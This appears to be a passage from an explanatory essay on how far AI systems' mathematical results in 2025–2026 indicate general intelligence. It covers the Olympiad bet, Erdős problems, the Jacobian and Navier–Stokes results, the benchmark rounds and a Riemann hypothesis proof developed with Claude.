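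Language models have been more like people in this respect. In Cline's 2026 test, every model except the weakest lost points only on problems 2, 3 and 6. The strong American team also lost most of its points on those three, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution*. A model's medal is therefore a better guide to its skill at other Olympiad problems than Christiano had reason to expect, but the medal doesn't help in judging the model's work outside mathematics.

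Christiano also said in advance how far a gold medal would change his mind. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit for a gold, because he had given it twice the probability that Christiano had (16% against 8%), and one bit is a factor of two. Without a gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome only a slightly higher probability than Yudkowsky had (92% against 84%).

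These would have been substantial changes of opinion about timing, but Christiano expected to learn much less about the nature of intelligence. He wrote that the bet "doesn't bear that much on deep facts about intelligence". He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and they had chosen the Olympiad partly because they could find few other clear disagreements. Yudkowsky stressed in reply that he had first named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view of the future than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the end of the world. The medal did not settle that disagreement, which has more to do with economic statistics than the Olympiad does.

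Yudkowsky won the bet. A comment by Christiano in Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* shows some confusion about whether the system had to exist before the 2025 contest or only by the end of the year, but he confirmed the result and the betting market resolved to yes. Christiano's 4% forecast fared better, because neither company's model solved problem 6. He had said that a gold without the hardest problems would shift his views in the same direction, but by less.

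## Erdős problems and the Jacobian conjecture, 2025–2026: how hard was the problem?

Every Olympiad problem has a known solution, and a strong contestant can solve one in a few hours. Nobody knows in advance how hard an open research problem is, so news reports usually use its age to indicate its difficulty. Many of the problems that AI systems solved in 2025 and 2026 came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of questions and offered cash for answers to some of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists Erdős's problems on a website and marks which are still open.

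Some of these problems have stayed open for a long time because they are deep. In 1946 Erdős asked how few different distances there can be among n points in a plane. Larry Guth and Nets Katz almost completely answered this in 2010, with tools that were new to the subject and that mathematicians later used on many other problems. But a problem can stay open because nobody is working on it, because everyone has guessed the wrong answer, or because the published question is not the one its author meant.

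### The October 2025 claim and Problem 124

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. It had instead found published solutions that Bloom did not know about. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" and Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, had made a similar announcement. He later said, in an explanation that Marcus reproduces in *Erdosgate*, that his point had been how well such tools help researchers navigate existing work. One of the problems had been solved 20 years earlier.

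"Open" on the website therefore meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. A problem that many people cared about would be unlikely to have stayed on the list for 20 years after someone solved it, so this one's age mostly reflected how little attention it had received. The episode embarrassed OpenAI, but finding a forgotten paper is a useful skill, and arguably closer to ordinary professional work than proving a theorem is.

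Problem 124 was open for another reason. The problem concerns writing large whole numbers as sums of powers, and the website stated an easier version than the one in an earlier paper. The website's version allowed the sums to include the number 1, which the paper's version ruled out. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, correctly proved the easier version.

Lean can't detect this kind of mistake. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe an even odder case, Problem 741, which doesn't specify which of several meanings of "density" it uses. An AI agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

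### The unit distance problem

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős posed it in 1946 and found that a square grid gives many such pairs. Since 25 = 0² + 5² = 3² + 4², a point well inside a grid has 12 others at distance 5. At distance √325 it has 24, because 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways. Shrinking the grid makes the chosen distance 1.

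Larger grids allow more such neighbours per point, but their number grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of unit distances is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture. Its proof shows that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With an exponent this small, n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before n^ε reached 2. The result matters because it concerns how fast the maximum number of unit distances grows as n tends to infinity.

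The model's idea came from algebraic number theory. The points of Erdős's grid can stand for the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Number theorists study many larger systems of this kind, called number fields, and each has a degree that measures its size. The construction works roughly like this:

1. In a number field of high degree, certain numbers form a regular lattice in a space with many coordinates, each of which is a point in a plane.
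2. The field can contain many numbers whose size is exactly 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of them to a lattice point moves it by one unit in each coordinate.
3. Take the lattice points inside a bounded region and keep only one coordinate of each. The result is a set of points in the plane, and pairs that were one unit apart still are.

Suppose each increase in degree multiplied the number of points by 100 and the number of neighbours per point by 1.1. The number of neighbours per point would then grow as about the 0.02 power of the number of points, and any fixed positive power is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture. The real factors are far less favourable, but the principle is the same. Erdős used more and more primes in a single number system, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems. Number theorists had known for decades that a suitable sequence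 of such systems exists.

### How the mathematicians judged it

Bloom was surprised and impressed, though a little less so when he learned that the result was a counterexample that generalised Erdős's own construction. He writes in the remarks by Alon and colleagues that to find it, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, think other number fields worth exploring, and know the relevant theory. Few people met all four conditions. Will Sawin adds that the obvious generalisation, which replaces the grid with one larger number field, gives the same bound as Erdős's whichever field one picks, so there is no obvious reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the degree increase, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

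Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who wrote the remarks would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one. Nobody can test that now, but it is plausible, and it suggests that the problem stayed open for 80 years more because mathematicians shared a wrong guess about the answer than because the problem was deep.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, at first misunderstood the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening thinking that it might soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

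Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. A solver without the hints can try every possible list. Ten yes-or-no hints make 1,024 lists, few enough for a machine to try them all, but 30 make about a billion. The unit distance proof seems to need only a few hints, such as to look for a counterexample and to try number fields of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that Guth and Katz's proof would need a longer list, though he says he is "speculating wildly". He would still have recommended the model's paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. He also expects AI to soon solve many problems that will be harder to explain away.

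Gary Marcus was more sceptical. A reader commenting on one of his posts quotes him as attributing the success to "systematic and patient exploration" of areas that most mathematicians find too exhausting. The reader replied sarcastically that patience and determination were now signs of inferiority. Another commenter suspected that OpenAI's mathematicians had tuned the undisclosed model to this problem. Bubeck gave the Washington Post a different account, which outsiders can't check. He said that it was a general model, not fine-tuned for mathematics, and that it worked without human input (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*).

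Marcus and Bloom largely agree about what the model did but differ over how much credit that deserves. Bloom adds that the model combined "superhuman levels of patience" with knowledge of a vast range of techniques. Whether this is evidence of general intelligence depends on where else such patience would help. It should help in finding security flaws in software, but much less in negotiating a contract, where the other side may walk away after one bad offer.

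### The Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, who would announce the Riemann proof four months later, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He said he had discovered it using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture goes back to the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939. It concerns maps that take a point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant of such a map, calculated from its derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small volumes near each point. If it is never zero, every point has a neighbourhood in which no two points land in the same place. The conjecture says that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first, so no two points anywhere land in the same place.

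*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) writes out Alpöge's map:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows school algebra can check this. For example, at the second point, f₃ is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

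Finding the map is much harder than checking it. Polynomials of degrees 7, 6 and 5 in three variables have a total of 260 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹²⁴ maps to try, and almost all of them would fail. Blind search has no chance of finding a counterexample without some idea of where to look. We can't tell from the formulas whether that idea came from Claude or from Alpöge, or how many attempts failed first.

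Two days after the announcement, Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that one could check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story" (Roytburg 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples by 20 July, and Speyer explained the geometry behind them on 23 July (Gao 2026, *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*). The map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. More than one tangent line usually passes through a given point, so the map can send several starting points to the same place. Gao extended the construction to every higher dimension, but the two-dimensional case is still open.

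By September Arno van den Essen, who wrote a book on the conjecture in 2000, had a paper called *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. All this suggests that mathematicians had missed a construction within their reach. But hindsight makes such judgements unreliable. As Tsimerman warned about the unit distance proof, it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious.

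### Announced successes and hidden failures

Adamczewski and Bloom quote a 2026 lecture by Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving any given open problem, and its developer tries it on all 652 problems that were open on Bloom's website when he and Adamczewski made their selection. The system should solve six or seven. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 99.9%, so the developer would almost certainly have something to announce even though the system fails 99 times in 100.

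On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that, it said, had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The solutions came from an internal version of the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Bloom called them "big news" and more significant than the unit distance result, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it spent $2,000 on without solving them.

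### First Proof

Some tests fix the list of problems in advance and report every result. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but not published, so no model can look up the answers. In the first round, in February 2026, anyone could take part and nobody formally graded the answers. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, recalls that AI solved about six to eight of the ten problems. OpenAI at first believed its model's answer to the second problem was probably right, but later accepted that it was wrong, so even a company with many mathematicians can misjudge a proof.

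The organisers ran the June round themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof Second Batch*. They had first tried the problems on several standard models, and none solved any within 30 minutes. Four systems then had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem, with no human help. Thirty experts graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

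The systems did best on problems that resembled published results. Three of them solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor had already published for a related case. On another problem, one system impressed the referees with an approach that differed from the human solution. The systems often explained the routine steps in great detail but skimmed over the hardest one. This fault also matters outside mathematics, because most readers of a legal or medical report don't have expert referees to find the weak step.

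Wrong answers lost points in the October round, so a system could score higher by declining to answer. Anthropic's system Siege declined five problems and solved three. First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, while ProofCouncil, an academic harness that combines several companies' models, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on the freely downloadable model Kimi K3 solved none. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the problems and the scoring had changed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the two rounds.

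### FrontierMath Erdős

First Proof's problems all have fairly short solutions, at most 12 pages in the October round. FrontierMath Erdős, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on problems that nobody had solved. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from those still open in August 2026, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human guidance. In the main run in September, five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

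Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets, which raised its total to five at a cost of more than $220,000. These extra attempts show how reliable GPT-6 Astra is, but they are not a fair comparison between models.

| Test | Problems | Had people solved them? | Solved by the best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, June 2026 | 10 | Yes, but not in public | 6 or 7 |
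| First Proof, October 2026 | 10 | Yes, but not in public | 9 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, fixed budget | 68 | No | 2 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | 68 | No | 5 |

The June figure comes from Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, which describes those answers as "basically right".

GPT-6 Astra's two successes in the main run were repeatable. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts and the other in all four. But none of the 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures succeeded. Requiring Lean may make the scores too low, since a model can find a valid argument but fail to write it in a form that Lean accepts.

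Three of the five solutions were proofs, so Gowers has less reason to be reassured that the unit distance result was a counterexample. One of the two disproofs concerned perhaps the oldest open Erdős problem, from 1931. It asks how small the largest member of a set of n whole numbers can be if all its subsets have different sums, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős thought the largest member could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but he was wrong, as he had been about unit distances.

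These tests estimate mathematical ability much better than a list of announcements does. They are still poor tests of general intelligence, because a well-educated adult would score zero on FrontierMath Erdős.

### Known moves and new concepts

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes between solving a problem by known moves and creating new concepts. A system might become superb at using known moves without being able to create new concepts, and on this view its theorems would be weak evidence of general intelligence. The unit distance result is a good example of solving a problem by known moves, because the model combined number fields, towers of such fields and Erdős's grid, all of which already existed, in a new way.

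Other mathematicians put similar weight on the work that comes before a proof. Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. Kevin Buzzard told Fortune that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, and that the questions they do ask are boring, obviously true or obviously false. In every test described here, the AI is given the question. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can do it.

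The distinction is hard to apply. Gowers doubts that mathematicians can do anything that current models can't do even in principle, and expects any remaining difference to be one of efficiency. A long enough series of known moves may produce something that people would call a new concept. Few people ever create an important mathematical concept, so matching a well-educated adult does not require it. The objection is stronger against claims that AI can replace leading researchers or is already superintelligent. A good test would be whether a model introduces a definition that mathematicians then adopt because it helps with their own problems.

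## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026: how much came from the model?

The seven Millennium Prize Problems are much more famous than anything on Bloom's list. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Until 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to a second in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). If the result holds up, it is by far the most important proof found by an AI model up to that point, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

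The unreleased model's contribution is hard to isolate because OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of it, spent millions of dollars on computing, and could draw on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid had worked out over several years.

### What the proof establishes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. They apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to every point of a fluid:

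∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure (divided by its density), ν its viscosity (internal friction), and f any outside force, such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a tiny parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means the fluid can't be compressed.

Engineers use these equations to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. But nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. Viscosity works against a singularity by smoothing out differences in speed.

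OpenAI's agents proved that a singularity can happen. In their solution, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and becomes longer and thinner as it speeds up. The fluid's energy stays finite because less and less fluid moves at the highest speeds. For example, if a region shrinks to half its width in every direction while its speed doubles, its mass falls to an eighth and the square of its speed quadruples, so its energy halves.

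The force is the controversial part. Anyone can produce a singularity by choosing a motion whose speed becomes infinite, putting it into the equation and solving for the force. But the force usually becomes infinite too, which makes the result worthless. The agents had to find a motion for which the other terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one of them is enough. Versions A and B state that a fluid with no outside force always remains smooth, either in endless space or in a repeating pattern. Versions C and D state that a fluid with some smooth force can break down in those same settings. OpenAI's agents proved C and D. This doesn't disprove A, because a fluid with no outside force might still remain smooth forever. The physicist Matt Strassler, in a post collected on Planet Musings (2026),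 notes that some people think the problem should not have allowed the force. That objection is to the Clay Institute's wording and doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description, told Quanta that he was thrilled.

Lean accepted a formal version of the proof that GPT-6 Astra wrote in 17 hours, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the Clay problem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted in September that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. The institute's rules require a two-year wait after publication, so it could not have accepted the proof by December 2026, whatever experts thought. At the end of October, Strassler described the result as proven, though he found even the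 human-readable version excessively complicated.

### How OpenAI ran the agents

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they ran the model on all six still open, along with some easier problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

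The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to others in their group. Researchers gave the different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups. One of the easier problems was whether a fluid with no viscosity, which the Euler equations describe, can develop a singularity without an outside force. Nearly 100 agents worked on this for about 50 hours and proved that it can.

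The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to gather each group's most useful ideas and share them with the others. Partway through, they replaced the model with a version that had been trained for longer. The proof arrived about 88 hours after the first agents started.

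The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on Navier–Stokes alone, roughly the length of a million books. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the computing cost several million dollars.

### The model, the computing, the harness and the human ideas

One could isolate the model's contribution by giving GPT-6 Astra the same number of agents, the same prompts and the same budget, and seeing how far it got. OpenAI doesn't describe such a comparison, but there is some indirect evidence.

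The human ideas came mainly from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Since 2013 most specialists had looked for singularities by simulating a promising flow on a computer and proving that the simulation's errors were too small to matter. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Martínez-Zoroa developed techniques that don't need a computer. By 2023 he and Córdoba, his supervisor, had proved that a fluid without viscosity can develop a singularity under a rough force.

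They built their solution from an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. Suppose you add finer and finer ripples to a surface, each half as high as the last but with four times as many waves per metre. The total height stays limited, but each ripple is twice as steep as the one before, so the surface ends up jagged. The remaining problem was to find layers whose forces add up to something smooth. Quanta reports that OpenAI's effort relied heavily on this work, and Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

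Their strategy was a very large hint by Gowers's measure of difficulty. But every specialist could read the same papers, and none had completed the last step. Two weeks before the announcement, Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI to look for singularities, warned that if his method found a candidate for Navier–Stokes, proving it correct could take years (Brown University, 2026).

The choice of problem helped too. The rumour was wrong in its details, but it suggested that a problem of this kind was within reach. Willison (2026) quotes Terence Tao's complaint that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it first. OpenAI also tried six Millennium problems, which made at least one success more likely. Knowing which of the four versions to attempt is a smaller advantage, equivalent to two yes-or-no hints, and OpenAI didn't have to guess because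 it tried all four.

The Euler result makes it less convincing to attribute the rest to the amount of computing, because the model solved that major open problem with a small fraction of the computing used for Navier–Stokes. Euler took 100 agents 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours. Navier–Stokes would have taken 880,000 if 10,000 agents had worked for all 88 hours, though the real figure is lower because the effort grew over time. Navier–Stokes may still have needed the larger effort.

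There is less evidence about the harness. In the October round of First Proof, ProofCouncil beat GPT-6 Astra by two problems at about 50 times the cost, which suggests that a harness can improve on a good model without being the main reason for success. In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis's conjecture about quantum computing. It had run an internal Claude model in its own harness. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he doesn't know what role the harness played compared with the model.

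The most useful comparison is with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, the people behind the rumour. They started from the same human ideas and used AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. After most of a year, they had a checked proof that a fluid without viscosity can develop a singularity under a smooth force, and an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. So expert guidance and existing models could get close to the full result. OpenAI's new model and its 10,000 agents then went further within days, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the computing.

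### The dispute over credit

Another question is whether OpenAI's model had help from Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI concentrated on outside forces only after hearing about the pair's work. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions, which contained their drafts. He says that OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer when he asked again about training. The Pioneer quotes him as saying that he was not making an accusation.

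OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it, and says that they accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule this out. It acknowledges that the pair were first to a result on the Euler equations with an outside force, and points out that its own Euler result is for a fluid with no such force.

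If the drafts did reach the training data, the model had another large hint, and the proof is weaker evidence that it can work out its own approach to a hard problem. It would still have had to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes, which the pair had not fully done. That step is substantial because even a little viscosity greatly changes how a fluid behaves.

### Gowers's inference

Mint's *Why should we care that AI is suddenly insanely good at math?* reports that, on the day of the announcement, Timothy Gowers guessed that a model capable of this "will be capable of doing lots of other things". He was discussing whether people still have a role in mathematics, so he may have meant other mathematics. He has contacts at OpenAI and free access to its models, but says in a Planet Musings post that the company has never paid him. His research group studies how people find proofs to teach computers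 to do the same, and he admits that the success of language models has removed one of the group's main motivations.

His inference holds only if the abilities behind this proof belong to the model and also work on other problems. That would be false if the proof depended mostly on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy, or on more computing than anyone will use for ordinary tasks.

In August, before the announcement, Schneier (2026) argued in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI's mathematical successes are mostly counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. The Navier–Stokes result is arguably both. Strassler considers counterexamples easier to find than proofs, as does Gowers in discussing the unit distance result. But unlike Alpöge's three polynomials, this counterexample required the agents to produce a long and difficult proof that an infinitely detailed motion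 and its force behave as claimed.

The objection to extending Gowers's inference beyond mathematics is stronger. Here too, the problem is that much other work lacks a reliable check. The agents' 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes were useful only because the agents could tell a sound step from an unsound one. Ten thousand agents designing a school curriculum could exchange as many messages without finding out which design was best.

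### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released evidence about the narrower version of Gowers's inference, that the model could do a lot of other mathematics. It published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 sets of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), they came from the same model as the Navier–Stokes proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that they cover algebra, geometry, number theory and logic. They also cover theoretical computer science, and one manuscript claims to prove a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

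The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so most of this work did not need 10,000 agents. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each set of results answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%, but this is a rough estimate because some results are partial and OpenAI published only those it considered significant. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems in the main run of FrontierMath Erdős, but OpenAI chose its own 4,000 problems, which may have been easier.

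Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. The list would help show the limits of the model's ability. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from the October release, because he assumed OpenAI had tried it.

About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. A company representative gave a slightly different figure, saying that about half of the results appeared without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 are 2.4% of the papers, but this doesn't measure the error rate, because few people had read the rest. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some to contain serious errors.

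Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University writes that a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on a favourite problem. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

Experts have had more success with the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important claim in computer science. The conjecture says that even if it is known that some choice of values satisfies 99% of a large set of simple equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% can be as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying the proof with other specialists. She identified its main innovation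 as a new code, a way of writing information with built-in redundancy. She also thinks a couple of its other ingredients are interesting in their own right. If computer scientists start using the code on their own problems, the model will have created a concept that people find useful, which goes beyond solving a problem with known methods.

Some mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because the questions were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this. If the suspicion is correct, it would weaken Buzzard's objection that machines are bad at asking questions.

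The release is good evidence that the model's ability extends across much of mathematics and that the Navier–Stokes proof was not a single lucky success. It doesn't test the objection about work that nobody can check, because all 722 manuscripts are about things that can be proved.

### The value of a theorem and the value of a model

People often complain that such results have no practical use, and for Navier–Stokes this is largely correct. A real fluid consists of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so the singularity has no immediate consequences for aircraft design. Aaronson says much the same about the proof of his own conjecture, which doesn't change how anyone builds quantum computers.

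Mathematics can become useful later, or in unexpected places. Number theory had few commercial uses until the 1970s, when it became a basis for encryption. Strassler reports that the physicist Matt Schwartz used Claude to solve new classes of integrals for particle physics, then looked for other sciences that needed the same integrals, which led to dozens of projects. In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, Borretti argues that chess results, unlike mathematical ones, don't help us understand planets or drugs. He concludes that a machine able to replace a mathematician is materially useful in a way that a better chess program is not.

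Even a useful theorem earns its discoverer very little, because anyone can use it for free once it is published. OpenAI could have earned at most the $1 million prize directly from the Navier–Stokes proof. It spent more than that on computing and does not intend to claim the prize. But a company can charge for a model whenever the model does something customers want, so customers may still pay for a model whose proofs they have no use for.

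So the low price of a theorem is not evidence that the model lacks general intelligence, and a famous theorem does not show that the model is commercially valuable. Lee suggests that appearing to approach AGI could help OpenAI before its planned stock-market launch, in which it reportedly hopes to be valued at up to $1.4 trillion. That valuation would reflect what investors expect. OpenAI had not released the model when it published the manuscripts, and no customer had paid to use it.

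## A proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on for about six weeks with an internal version of Claude. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, ten weeks earlier, came from thousands of agents that worked with little human guidance. Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and his own account is almost the only evidence of how he and the model divided the work.

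### Zeros and primes

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum equals a product with one factor for each prime number, so the function contains information about the primes. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, and studied where it equals zero. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the others have a = 1/2.

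A standard formula estimates the number of primes below any number x. Each zero adds to the error of that estimate, and the contribution of a zero with real part a grows roughly like xᵃ. If every a is 1/2, making x 100 times larger makes the possible error only a little more than ten times larger. A single zero with a = 0.9 would eventually let the error grow about 63 times for the same increase in x. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the example of the first trillion whole numbers, where the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by 38,262. The hypothesis implies that the error there is at most about 1.1 million, and it implies the same kind of limit for numbers too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

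Mathematicians had long expected the hypothesis to be true and had proved many other results by assuming it or a more general version. Alpöge's proof also covers the version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function. It does not cover wider families of L-functions, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out.

### From October to November

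Progress had already sped up before Alpöge began. In August he and Ralph Furman proved that more than two-thirds of the zeros lie where the hypothesis puts them, up from a previous record of a little over two-fifths. Anthropic credited an unreleased version of Claude. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of 6 October included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the claim that no zero has a real part above some fixed number smaller than 1. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see that in his lifetime, and in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* he calls the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

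Alpöge announced his result in a four-page note with a timeline that he says Claude compiled. The timeline also starts on 6 October, with an entry about Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 gave a new proof of a similar statement for a simpler number system. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have. It constructs a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution, so that each solution counts several times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, there are at most 100 solutions.

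Mathematicians can show that a solution of a polynomial counts ten times by taking the polynomial's derivatives. This doesn't work for whole numbers, because a number like 12 has no variable to differentiate. Alpöge instead uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that Claude suggested making the chain as long as the square root of X, where X is the size of the sum over primes that the proof has to control. If X is a trillion, the chain has about a million lifts.

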